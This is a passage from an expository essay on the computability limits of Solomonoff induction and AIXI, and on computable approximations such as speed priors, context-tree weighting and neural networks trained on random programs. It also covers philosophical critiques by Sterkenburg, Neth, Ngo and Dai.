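1. Estimate M's forecasts for another 1 after no bits, after 1, after 11 and so on, taking turns among them, until one of the estimates passes 1/2. Write down the 1s that precede that forecast. The search always ends, because endless 1s are a computable sequence and M's forecasts on it tend to 1.
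2. Write a 0.
3. Repeat the search with further 1s after everything written so far, then write another 0, and continue in this way forever.

The sequence is computable, so M's forecasts for the actual next bit must tend to 1. But M assigns each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, because its forecast for a 1 at that point is above 1/2. This contradiction shows that no program can approach the forecasts from below.

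The search has to alternate between forecasts because an estimate that stays below 1/2 might belong to a forecast that never exceeds 1/2, and the program only needs to find one that does. The same construction rules out approaching the forecasts from above. We would look for a point where M's forecast for a 0 had fallen below 1/2, and then write a 0.

This result weakens the case for using lower semicomputable semimeasures. Their advantage was that the mixture over all of them is itself one of them, but Sterkenburg points out that this helps only with priors. A predictor needs forecasts, and the forecasts from a lower semicomputable prior need not be lower semicomputable.

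### AIXI

AIXI, an agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, learns from a version of the universal mixture that allows for its own actions, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. If a program could calculate AIXI's choices, a computable environment could use that program to give no reward as long as the agent made those choices, and full reward forever after its first different choice. AIXI would eventually expect almost no reward from continuing as before, but would still give this environment enough weight to prefer a different choice, which is a contradiction. Ties are also a problem, because a program that can only estimate two expected rewards may never determine whether they are exactly equal. An agent that accepts any action within a fixed margin of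 the best avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter show that it is limit-computable if rewards count even when the environment later ends. Under Hutter's original definition, which counts only futures that continue forever, they prove that on some universal machines even a nearly optimal agent is not limit-computable. Their 2017 paper states that exact AIXI is not limit-computable under the revised definition either, but the bounds it lists don't establish this. They place exact AIXI in Δ3, and show only that on one specific machine it is at least as hard as the halting problem.

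### Oracles and the repeated diagonal argument

A halting oracle would let an agent predict with M. For any string x and fraction q, we can write a program that runs the approximation procedure and halts as soon as the total exceeds q. The agent can then find out whether M(x) is greater than q by asking the oracle whether this program halts. Since M(x) is between 0 and 1, ten questions that each halve the range locate it to within 1/1,024. With enough questions, the agent can calculate M's forecasts to any precision and so learn every computable sequence.

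The oracle also makes new methods and new sequences possible. An agent with the oracle can generate the diagonal sequence of any forecasting method that uses it, including M. Another method that uses the same oracle predicts that sequence perfectly.

Enlarging the mixture to include every program allowed to consult the halting oracle does not solve the problem, because that oracle decides halting only for ordinary programs. To use the larger mixture, the agent would need a stronger oracle that decides which oracle-consulting programs halt, and with that oracle it could generate sequences that the larger mixture fails to predict. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal proofs together rule out a universal method at every level of the hierarchy. Putnam's proof applies to forecasts that an agent can calculate with a given oracle, and Sterkenburg's applies to forecasts that it can approximate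 from below.

How much the universal prior's uncomputability matters depends on the goal. An agent with a halting oracle can learn any computable sequence. But no oracle is enough for an agent to do about as well as every method it could have used instead, because each oracle also adds to the methods it must match.

Leike and Hutter set a less demanding standard. They require an ideal to be at least limit-computable, because they consider it useless if an ordinary program can't approximate it. M's forecasts meet this standard, and one could argue that M is the best available compromise between Putnam's two conditions. Sterkenburg replies that it could just as well count as a failure on both. He also doubts that limit-computability makes a method usable. If a program decides when to stop improving each estimate, the forecasts are computable and no longer universal. If no program can make that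 decision, the forecaster relies on an ability that no computer has. This seems a sound objection to the claim that anyone could forecast with M itself, though an approximation might still be valuable without being universal.

### Uncomputable conditioning with a computable prior

For streams of bits, all of this uncomputability comes from the prior. If a computable prior gives the data a positive probability, the forecast from Bayes' rule is a ratio of two computable numbers, and a program can calculate it to any precision.

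The difficulty arises when an observation is a real number, such as an exact length. Each exact value usually has probability zero, so the ratio that normally defines conditional probability becomes 0/0, and mathematicians use a less direct definition. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, show that the conditional probability can be uncomputable even if a program can generate the hypothesis and the observation together.

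The first example starts with a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, a program picks a fraction between 0 and 1 at random, giving every fraction a positive probability. If it lands tails, the program picks a number uniformly from the whole interval, which is irrational with probability one. Given the exact number, the probability that the coin landed heads is 1 if the number is a fraction and 0 if it is irrational. But any finite string of digits could begin either kind of number, so no program that reads the digits one by one can compute this probability.

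In that example the conditional probability jumps everywhere between 0 and 1. To show that these jumps aren't the whole problem, Ackerman and colleagues built another example in which it varies continuously, apart from jumps at points with total probability zero. A random process first picks a program number N, giving program 0 a probability of 0.8, program 1 a probability of 0.16, and each later program a fifth of the one before. It then generates the binary digits of a number X. Each digit is a fair coin flip, except that if program N halts at step k, digit k comes from a biased coin that gives 0 with probability 2/3.

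A computer can easily generate X. To produce digit k, it runs program N for k steps and uses the biased coin if the program halts at step k. Inferring N from X is much harder. If program n halts at step k and digit k of X is 0, Bayes' rule multiplies the program's prior probability by 4/3, because the biased coin gives that digit a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. If digit k is 1 instead, the factor is 2/3. If program n never halts, the factor is 1. The rule then divides every product by the same total.

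If we know that some simple program runs forever, we can find out whether program n halts by comparing how the two programs' probabilities change. If they change by the same factor, program n runs forever. If the factors differ by a third, it halts. Approximate conditional probabilities are enough for this test, so a program that could calculate them for nearly every X would solve the halting problem. Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program can calculate these conditional probabilities on any set of observations with a total probability above 5/6. In a more elaborate version of the example, the conditional probabilities can be differentiated any number of times but are still uncomputable. A halting oracle is enough to calculate the conditional probabilities in the original example, just as it is for M's forecasts.

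The work grew out of probabilistic programming, in which a user writes a program that simulates data and general-purpose software infers the likely causes of real data. The theorem shows that no such software can handle every model. Ackerman and colleagues also prove a stronger result about software that outputs only true facts about conditional probabilities and may output nothing when it can't establish an answer. For any such software, every model can be described in a way that makes the software output nothing informative.

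Statisticians nevertheless apply Bayes' rule successfully every day. Ackerman and colleagues explain this with several conditions, each of which is enough to make conditioning computable:

- The observation takes separate values, such as whole numbers or strings of bits, and each has a positive probability.
- There is a bounded, computable formula for the probability density of the observation under each hypothesis, as in most textbook models.
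- The observation is a real quantity plus independent noise, and the noise has a bounded, computable density.
- The data form an exchangeable sequence, one whose probability does not depend on the order of the observations, and a program can generate such sequences. This case comes from earlier work by Freer and Roy.

Most scientific measurements meet the noise condition, since no instrument is exact. Noise makes conditioning computable even in the example that encodes the halting problem, because it blurs the distant digits of X. As the noise shrinks, the answers approach the noiseless ones, but no program can calculate how small the noise must be for a given accuracy.

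Even when conditioning is computable, it may be too slow to be practical. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. If someone applies such a function to a random string of n bits and reveals only the result, a program can compute the conditional probability of each possible original string by trying all 2^n of them, but for n = 256 that is more than 10^77 strings.

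## What computable approximations keep and lose

No program can forecast with M itself, but one can use part of M by leaving out long programs, giving slow ones less weight, or keeping only hypotheses that are easy to calculate with. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor still fails to learn some computable sequence. Approximations differ in which sequences they can learn and how much computation they need.

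### Limits on length and running time

The simplest way to approximate M is to limit the sum that defines it. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) count only programs of at most L bits and stop each one after s steps. The resulting sum is the string's bounded prior.

There are about 2^(L+1) programs. With L = 20 and s = 1,000, running them takes about 2 billion steps, or two seconds at a billion steps per second. Each extra bit doubles the work, so with L = 60 it would take more than 70,000 years.

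The bounded prior keeps M's guarantee for data that some program can print within the limits. If that program is k bits long, the prior gives the data a probability of at least 2^(−k), so the total surprisal is at most k bits. There is no guarantee for other data. For example, a program that prints one bit per step has printed only 1,000 bits when its time runs out, so any longer string has probability 0.

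An endless stream therefore requires limits that keep rising. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), one reader suggests running all programs of up to N bits for N steps, with N as large as resources allow. The reader notes that this gives no error bounds, but that penalizing slow programs would.

### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed such a penalty in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. His speed prior runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. The prior is

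S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where i runs over the phases and p over the programs that print x in phase i.

A slow program first prints x in a late phase, so it contributes little to Schmidhuber's prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program p of length ℓ(p) that takes t steps to print x contributes 2^(−2ℓ(p))/t, up to a constant factor. They also propose a variant in which the contribution is 2^(−ℓ(p))/t, so doubling the running time halves it, as does adding one bit to the program. If a 20-bit program takes 2^20 steps (about a million), it contributes 2^(−20) to M, 2^(−40) to the variant and 2^(−60) to Schmidhuber's prior.

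The penalty makes both speed priors computable. The phases after phase k together add at most 2^(−k) to Schmidhuber's prior, so the first 20 phases, which take about 40 million steps, give its value to within about 0.000001. For the variant, Filan and colleagues can guarantee only that the later phases add at most 2/(k + 1), because many long programs might each print x quickly. Reaching the same accuracy by their method would take about 2 million phases, and the number of steps would have about 600,000 digits.

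A forecast is useful only if its error is small compared with the probability of the data, which can shrink exponentially as the data grow. The method of Filan and colleagues therefore takes exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior. For the variant, it takes doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Both priors can learn any sequence that some program prints in polynomial time, meaning that the time to print n bits grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits in n² steps. The variant's total surprisal is then at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits, or about 140 bits for the first million bits of data. A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit makes at most 140 errors on those million bits. M's total surprisal would never exceed 100 bits, but the variant's grows without limit, because printing n bits takes at least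 n steps and the variant therefore never gives an n-bit string a probability above 1/n.

For random data, only the variant has a proven guarantee. Suppose a program can estimate the true measure in polynomial time, and a predictor using that measure would make E errors on average. Filan and colleagues prove that the variant makes at most 2D + 2√(ED) more errors on average, where D grows no faster than a multiple of log n. With E = 10,000 and D = 50, that is about 1,500 extra errors. They suspect that Schmidhuber's prior has no such guarantee, because it penalizes each bit of a program twice. A program for n coin flips usually needs about n bits, so their argument gives a lower bound of only about 2^(−2n) on the prior's probability for such a string, whereas the fair coin gives it probability 2^(−n).

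Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, even approximately. If one were, a program could print its diagonal sequence in polynomial time. The predictor would then be wrong about every bit of a sequence on which it can make only about log n errors. This is Putnam's argument with "computable in polynomial time" in place of "computable". In 1989 Vladimir Vovk showed that a predictor can run in polynomial time if we fix a time limit for the hypotheses in advance, but it may fail on hypotheses that take longer.

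Schmidhuber also gives a reason to believe in the penalty. One short program can run all programs in turn and produce every computable universe as fast as that universe's own quickest program, up to a constant factor. In *The New AI*, he supposes that our universe's history is sampled from the speed prior, or from one that reflects a less efficient calculation. This is a much stronger assumption than that the universe is computable. In a world where the first n bits take 2^n steps to compute, the variant's limit on surprisal is n bits plus the program's length, which is no better than the limit for guessing.

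### Context-tree weighting

A narrower class of hypotheses can require far less computation. Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, assumes that the chance that the next bit is 1 depends only on the last few bits, though how many matter can vary. For example, the chance might be 0.9 if the last bit was 1, 0.5 if the last two were 10, and 0.2 if they were 00. These three contexts are the leaves of a tree.

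The method mixes all the trees up to some maximum depth. For a depth of 24, the number of trees has nearly three million digits, but the method doesn't have to consider them one at a time. In each context it estimates the chance of a 1 as (ones + ½)/(n + 1), where n is the number of bits that have followed that context and "ones" is how many of them were 1s. This is Carnap's rule with λ = 1. If C(s) is the probability that this rule gives to all the bits that have followed context s, the mixture comes from

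P(s) = ½ · C(s) + ½ · P(0s) · P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the two contexts that look one bit further back. At the maximum depth, P(s) is simply C(s). The first half of the formula covers trees that stop at s, and the second covers trees that go deeper. The value for the empty context is the probability that the whole mixture gives to the data. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the most recent bits, so a mixture of depth 24 has to update just 25 values.

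Dominance again limits the surprisal. Compared with someone who knows the true tree and all its probabilities, the mixture has at most

2k − 1 + k · (½ · log₂(n/k) + 1)

extra bits of surprisal, where k is the number of contexts in the tree and n, which must be at least k, is the number of bits observed since the first full context. The 2k − 1 is the cost of finding the tree, and the rest is the cost of learning the probabilities. With three contexts and a million bits, the limit is about 36 bits.

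The sequence 01010101..., which defeats the rule of succession, is easy for this method because each bit determines the next. A stream that repeats 30 zeros followed by a 1 is harder. A mixture of depth 24 can't distinguish seven positions in each cycle, because the preceding 24 bits are all zeros. A 1 comes next at only one of those positions, so the mixture's forecast for a 1 there settles at 1/7. Its surprisal stays at about 4.1 bits per cycle forever, although a very short program prints the stream.

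| Approximation | Work | What it is guaranteed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Programs of at most L bits, run for s steps | About 2^(L+1) · s steps | Data that a program prints within the limits |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Exponential in the length of the data | Sequences that a program prints in polynomial time |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | Doubly exponential | The same sequences, and random data whose measure a program can estimate in polynomial time |
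| Context-tree weighting of depth D | D + 1 updates per bit | Sources in which only the last D bits matter |

### Neural networks trained on random programs

No program can calculate M(x), but it is easy to sample from M by feeding coin flips to a universal machine. The predictor with the lowest average surprisal on samples from any mixture is the mixture itself. Grau-Moya and colleagues used this fact to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction.

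The researchers generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions, and gave each program 200 memory cells. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output, so the networks' target was a bounded prior instead of M. Training used 64 million sequences, in 500,000 rounds of 128. They compared five kinds of network in three sizes, including transformers, the design behind most large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

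In a separate experiment, they trained networks on sources that context-tree weighting handles, where the best possible forecasts are known. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched context-tree weighting. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did best. A network can learn to imitate a vast Bayesian mixture almost perfectly on data like its training data and still fail on longer sequences from the same source.

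For the random programs, the researchers had no exact answer to compare with. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed redundant instructions, and used the shortened program's prior probability to set an upper bound on the ideal predictor's surprisal. Every network had lower surprisal than this bound, and larger networks generally did better. But the researchers call the bound loose, so this result doesn't show that a network came close to the ideal. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, training on random programs made the transformers slightly more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee that any network is universal.

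Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a small training error can matter. Let η be the trained predictor's total extra surprisal compared with the exact mixture, averaged over streams drawn from that mixture. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the trained predictor's total expected squared error, adding the errors for 0 and for 1, is at most about

1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

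The second term can be very large. Suppose that the true hypothesis has weight 2^(−20) and predicts its stream with certainty, and that the mixture gives some opening segment of the stream a probability of about 2^(−20). We then replace the mixture's next 10,000 forecasts after that segment with 1/2. Each change adds at most one bit of surprisal, and under the mixture only about one stream in a million begins with that segment, so η is less than 0.01. But if the hypothesis is true, all 10,000 bad forecasts are certain to occur. Their squared errors add up to 5,000, while the exact mixture's total is at most about 14.

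For a universal mixture, w is about 2^(−K), so this penalty can grow exponentially with the complexity of the hypothesis. Li and Teng prove that it does so for infinitely many hypotheses. But if the hypotheses encountered in use are drawn from the training prior, the average extra error is only proportional to η. For cases in between, they show that if no hypothesis is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average error is at most proportional to log C + Cη.

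Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on average but poorly on rare tasks, and they recommend adding training data for rare tasks that matter. Their theorems show that such a gap is possible, but experiments would have to test whether it explains the failures of actual models.

### The case for a gold standard

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems, even though no program can compute it. In their neural network study, Hutter and his colleagues similarly call the prior essentially the best universal predictor once we have chosen a machine. On any data, M's total surprisal exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. The bounded priors approach M as the limits on program length and running time rise, so more computing power brings us closer to the ideal.

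Philosophers have defended unattainable ideals more generally. Sterkenburg explains that Carr defends ideal standards even if no real reasoner could meet them, because a reasoner could still approximate them. Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that, on suitable measures, people whose beliefs are closer to coherent get more of the benefits that make coherence worth having, such as accuracy and protection from bets that are sure to lose.

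This suggests testing whether closer approximations to M have more of what makes it valuable. In one respect they do, since higher limits let a predictor learn more sequences. But M's distinctive advantage is that it learns every computable sequence, which no computable approximation does, however high its limits. A closer approximation also doesn't improve every forecast, because a newly included program may fit the data so far and then predict the wrong bit.

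### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that two standard defences of Solomonoff induction can't be used together. One answers the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and the other answers the objection that nobody can compute it. His argument has five steps:

1. Priors based on different machines dominate each other, so their forecasts converge with probability one. Defenders conclude that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run.
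2. Nobody can compute these priors, so defenders propose using computable approximations.
3. To be usable and coherent, such an approximation must be a computable probability measure. By Putnam's argument, it gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
4. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, in which case they don't dominate each other and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.
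5. Defenders must therefore give up either guaranteed convergence or computability.

Suppose a loop printing zeros takes 20 bits on a natural machine and 1,020 bits on a gruesome one. For each machine, we build an approximation that mixes the fair coin with the endless sequences that programs of up to 500 bits print. Each approximation is a mixture of finitely many computable measures, so it is computable. If the data are all zeros, the natural approximation becomes nearly certain that the next bit is 0. The gruesome approximation doesn't include the loop, which is over the 500-bit limit. Once the data have ruled out all its sequences, only the fair coin remains, and the probability it gives to 0 stays at 1/2 forever. With the full prior, the gruesome machine's forecast would also have become nearly certain.

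Neth uses a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) to show how far apart two priors can move. If one prior gives a positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give a positive probability to polarisation, in which the largest difference between their probabilities for any event tends to 1 as both are updated on the same evidence. In the example, the natural approximation's probability that every later bit will be 0 approaches 1, while the gruesome approximation's stays at 0.

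The theorem doesn't show that polarisation is likely. If the endless zeros have a weight of 2^(−20), the natural approximation may give this case of polarisation a probability of about one in a million. Also, the two approximations can disagree forever only if at least one leaves out the true measure, because otherwise both converge to it and therefore to each other.

Someone who can't decide between two approximations can also mix them equally. By dominance, the mixture's total surprisal is at most one bit more than that of the better one. With 1,024 approximations, it is at most ten bits more than that of the best one. The choice within any particular list therefore matters much less. But no program can mix every computable approximation, so people with different lists may still disagree forever.

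Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to agree about which events have probability zero. This would restore convergence, but everyone would have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid ruling any out. Another reply is that the universal prior is an agent's real prior and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. That reply works only if a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, which Neth doubts.

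Neth's argument seems to succeed against anyone who claims that a usable prior can also be universal and objective. As he says, it does not threaten subjective Bayesians, who already accept that a prior expresses substantive assumptions about the world. They can use a computable mixture and defend its assumptions directly.

### What counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg doubts that calling a system an approximation of M means much. He argues that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and set of limits.

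A bounded prior can imitate the rule of succession, which never learns the sequence 01010101.... Let V be a universal machine that reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is 1, V uses the remaining bits as coin flips to generate a sequence according to the rule of succession. If it is 0, V counts to 10^100 and then runs an ordinary universal machine on the remaining bits. With a limit of a billion steps, only programs that start with 1 print anything. V's bounded prior, once normalised, therefore makes essentially the same forecasts as the rule of succession on any string short enough for the limits. If we raise the limits far enough, the same procedure approaches a universal prior.

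We could exclude the rule of succession by choosing an ordinary machine before looking at the method. A short program on such a machine prints 01010101..., so any reasonable approximation will soon learn this sequence, which the rule of succession never does. But we would still need a reason to prefer the ordinary machine, and M's guarantees give none because they hold for every universal machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues face this problem in practice. They note that their random programs don't necessarily favor the tasks people care about, and they would like to adjust the distribution of programs to favor those tasks.

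Sterkenburg applies the objection to recent work on why neural networks generalize well. Mingard and colleagues (2025) choose a network's parameters at random and observe which function on strings of bits the network computes. The probability of getting a function f falls roughly as 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃(f) is the complexity of f as estimated by Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method. The result holds for different ways of choosing the parameters. Mingard and colleagues see an "interesting qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, since both include all hypotheses in principle and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones.

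Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important, but doubts that the comparison with Solomonoff explains it. Every probability distribution corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so any prior favors what is simple by some measure. The networks succeed if their particular bias suits the data, which the optimality of M doesn't establish. He recommends studying which data suit that bias. This seems right, although the finding does identify a specific bias that researchers can test.

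He also thinks that "approximate M" amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. His own account of regret, the extra surprisal of one predictor compared with another, suggests that this advice has more content than he allows. By dominance, a mixture's regret relative to a predictor of weight w is at most −log₂ w. Expanding a list from one predictor to 1,024, with equal weights, therefore adds at most ten bits of surprisal in total, however long the stream. If one of the new predictors is better than the original by a tenth of a bit per step, the mixture makes up those ten bits within 100 steps.

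The main drawback of a longer list is usually the extra computation, since the mixture may have to run every predictor on the list. The regret bound doesn't determine whether that computation is worthwhile. The bound applies to any computable list of computable predictors and doesn't involve M, so a reasoner can get a guarantee relative to a restricted class without treating the universal prior as an ideal.

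### A different kind of thing

Richard Ngo raises a more basic objection in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He disputes the view that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal of rationality that should guide how we think about less capable reasoners. He considers a version of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. Ngo's version contains the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. It would behave like an ideal agent for that long without doing anything like reasoning, so studying it would reveal little about how reasoning works.

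Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian agent is misleading in the same way. That agent calculates what every possible universe would do, whereas a person works with incomplete hypotheses and has to decide what to think about. Two processes might give the same answers in the limit of infinite resources but have little else in common.

He illustrates the practical problem with a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes considering every sceptical hypothesis she can think of, calculating her probabilities to many digits and no longer testing her theories by making predictions in advance. Bob, who recommended the ideal, tells her each time that the proposal is a bad idea for someone with limited time and human biases. An agent with unlimited computation loses nothing by considering every hypothesis, but a person who tried would never finish. Copying one feature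 of the ideal can therefore make a person's reasoning worse.

One commenter replies that the ideal is like a Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine that no real engine can surpass in efficiency. The equations of thermodynamics don't improve an engine by themselves, but they give engineers a target. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures, while nobody can calculate M's surprisal on a given set of data. Grau-Moya and colleagues could find an upper bound for it because they had generated the data themselves and so knew a program that produces the data, which people who study nature usually don't.

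In his dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that we become less confused about a problem once we can write a program that would solve it with unlimited computing power. A commenter, John Maxwell, replies that we could sort a list by trying every possible order, but that this is nothing like a practical sorting method. For 20 items there are more than 2 × 10^18 orders, while a good algorithm needs fewer than 100 comparisons. The slow method still specifies the right answer, and we can easily check whether a faster algorithm has found it. M is also a specification, but we have no general way to check a forecast against it.

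For restricted classes of hypotheses, the ideal can describe the forecasts a practical method makes. Context-tree weighting produces exactly the forecasts of the full Bayesian mixture over its trees. The number of trees has millions of digits, but the method makes 25 updates per bit and never examines the trees one by one. The neural networks that matched it learned to produce nearly the same forecasts in another way. In these cases the ideal specifies the correct forecasts, so researchers can check a method's forecasts against them, but it gives little indication of how to calculate them efficiently.

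## Agents that are part of the world they predict

Solomonoff's agent is outside the data stream it predicts. But people and computers are part of the physical world, so the laws of nature limit what they can calculate, and their choices affect what they and others later observe. Whether any agent could achieve ideal induction therefore depends partly on physics and partly on which other agents are in the world.

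### Two Church–Turing theses

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, that is, any procedure a person could follow by rote with pencil, paper and unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that recent writers on the mind often misunderstand the thesis. Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, explain that in 1936 Turing and Alonzo Church were concerned only with human calculation.

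The physical Church–Turing thesis is a claim about what physical systems can do. *Physical Computability Theses* (Copeland and Shagrir) distinguishes modest, bold and super-bold versions of it. The modest version concerns only physical systems that compute, and the other two claim more. Nobody yet knows whether any of them is true. Like Sterkenburg, Copeland argues in *Physical Uncomputability* (2017) that the original Church–Turing thesis does not imply that the physical world is computable.

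If someone built a hypercomputer, a machine that computes what no Turing machine can, one of the two theses could be false while the other remained true. Button (2009), in *SAD Computers and Two Versions of the Church–Turing Thesis*, examines one proposal for such a machine and concludes that it challenges only the physical thesis, because a person working by rote would still be unable to do what the machine did. Nobody has yet built a working hypercomputer.

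If the modest thesis holds, a program could make any forecast that a person or machine can, so Putnam's argument applies to people and machines too. It also applies to agents that flip coins, because a program can calculate the average forecast such an agent would make and then make the next bit the one that this average doesn't favor. The actual bit then gets an average probability of at most about 1/2 at every step, which couldn't happen if the agent's forecasts were sure to approach certainty.

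If the modest thesis fails, some device might answer halting questions, and its owner could forecast with M. But other people's devices could then generate streams that no hypothesis in M describes, which would make the world harder to predict. Some uncomputable processes also wouldn't help anyone compute M. If radioactive decay is truly random, it almost certainly produces an uncomputable sequence, but random bits don't help a program decide which programs halt.

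### Having a prior and approximating it

Assuming the modest thesis holds, one reply to Neth's dilemma is that a person can still have M as a prior and use a program only to estimate and report it. A referee raised this objection, and Neth grants that it would escape the dilemma if anyone could really have such a prior. He answers that, although it is hard to say what makes a prior an agent's own, a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one.

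Two agents could run the same forecasting program forever. One claims that its prior is the universal prior M, which the program estimates, while the other claims that the program's forecasts are its beliefs. Both would accept the same bets after any data, so if a prior is a disposition to act, they have the same prior, and it is computable.

Referring to a probability is different from being that confident, just as a person can refer to the number of stars in the galaxy without having any idea how large it is. So the first agent could reply that it has M in mind, and a person can certainly refer to M, since its definition fits on a page, but that doesn't make the agent as confident as M's probabilities require.

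A better reply would appeal to how the agent corrects itself. We say that a pocket calculator adds, although it can't handle numbers with a thousand digits, because the same method would work with more memory. M's forecasts are limit-computable, so an agent that kept recalculating a forecast from the same data would eventually settle on M's, and perhaps this is enough to make M its prior. But unlike a calculator, which finishes its sum, the agent has to act without knowing whether its estimate has settled. If a program determines when it stops recalculating, the forecasts it acts on are computable again. Neth's doubt therefore seems justified for the probabilities that guide action, whatever we call the agent's prior.

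### Worlds that no program can generate

The bolder physical theses bear on whether M's hypotheses include the true measure. That measure may be missing if nature contains uncomputable processes, even ones that nobody can use to calculate anything.

In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines aliens who offer to sell us black boxes that answer one halting question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to believe the aliens, but an AI that uses the universal prior forbids the sale. It gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it attributes the sample's record to chance.

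Dominance provides an answer, because it limits M's surprisal even in a world that no program could generate. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, repeated the complaint that the prior assumes a computable universe. Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that M only has to compete with computable ways of reasoning about the universe. If the scientists' own reasoning is computable, they can't predict the box much better than M does.

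M also would not give the box's record a probability as low as that of a run of lucky guesses. If the scientists ask about programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, the correct answers form the stream of halting bits described earlier, and M's total surprisal over the first million is only about 20 bits, plus a constant. The next million answers add about one more bit. M gives probability zero to the claim that the box will answer every question correctly, but after a long run of correct answers, it will nearly always give a high probability to the correct answer to the next question.

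M can also learn to rely on the box. Suppose the scientists use it to calculate the binary digits of a Chaitin number, which is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips determine its program. No program can predict these digits better than guessing by more than a constant number of bits, so M's surprisal is about one bit per digit. If a second box then prints the same digits, M can learn that the second copies the first, because copying is computable. Suppose the copying hypothesis takes 50 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that the second box flips coins. After 50 matching digits the two are equally likely, and after 70 copying is about a million times as likely.

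An agent with its own halting oracle could predict the first box's digits too, and its advantage over M would grow without limit. Dai wondered whether a person could gain such an advantage by adding a hypercomputer to their own mind. The person could do so only by keeping the hypercomputer's output out of M's data. Otherwise, a program could combine that output with the rest of the data, and M predicts nearly as well as any such program.

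A more powerful prior could include halting oracles but would leave out something else. Dai considered weighting objects by the length of their descriptions in set theory instead of the length of their programs. The resulting prior gives probability zero to a device that can decide whether any statement of set theory is true. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later post by Dai, argues that every formal theory of induction has a similar gap.

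His argument is modelled on Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in a given number of words". Take any prior P on finite strings that we can define. For each n, let x(n) be the first string, in a fixed order, to which P gives a probability below 4^(−n). We can define another prior that gives x(n) a probability of at least 2^(−n). This is more than 2^n times what P gives it, so P doesn't dominate the new prior. So no prior we can define dominates every prior we can define. This is a fair objection to calling M the one correct set of beliefs, but it doesn't help a computable person predict better than M, because finding these strings for a universal prior requires an oracle.

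Dominance limits M's surprisal, but other measures of prediction can give a different result. Dai described a being that uses a hypercomputer to always choose the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. If we count correct guesses, M is never right. A program that always guesses 0 is right whenever M predicts 1, which happens infinitely often, since otherwise the stream would end in endless 1s and M would come to predict them. Yudkowsky preferred to judge by surprisal, and M's total surprisal exceeds that of a fair coin by only a finite number of bits. Surprisal seems the better measure of what an agent believes, but an agent that used M and had to act on its best guess would still be wrong every time.

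### When the world contains an equal

Such an opponent need not be more powerful than M. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose a bit in every round. Alice wins if the bits match, and Bob wins if they differ. Alice does best to choose the bit she expects from Bob, and Bob does best to choose the opposite of the bit he expects from Alice.

| Alice expects from Bob | Bob expects from Alice | Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Correct forecast |
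|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bob's |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Alice's |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alice's |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Bob's |

Each player wins exactly when the other's forecast fails, so exactly one forecast is right in each round. Wolpert's proof that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other uses the same conflict.

Suppose that both players have a halting oracle and use M to forecast each other's next bit from the other's bits so far. If Alice's bits formed a computable sequence, Bob's forecasts would all be right from some round on. From then on, his bits would be the opposite of hers, so they would be computable too, and Alice's forecasts would eventually all be right as well. That is impossible, because one forecast fails in every round. The same reasoning shows that Bob's bits can't form a computable sequence either, so each player faces a sequence that no program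 can print.

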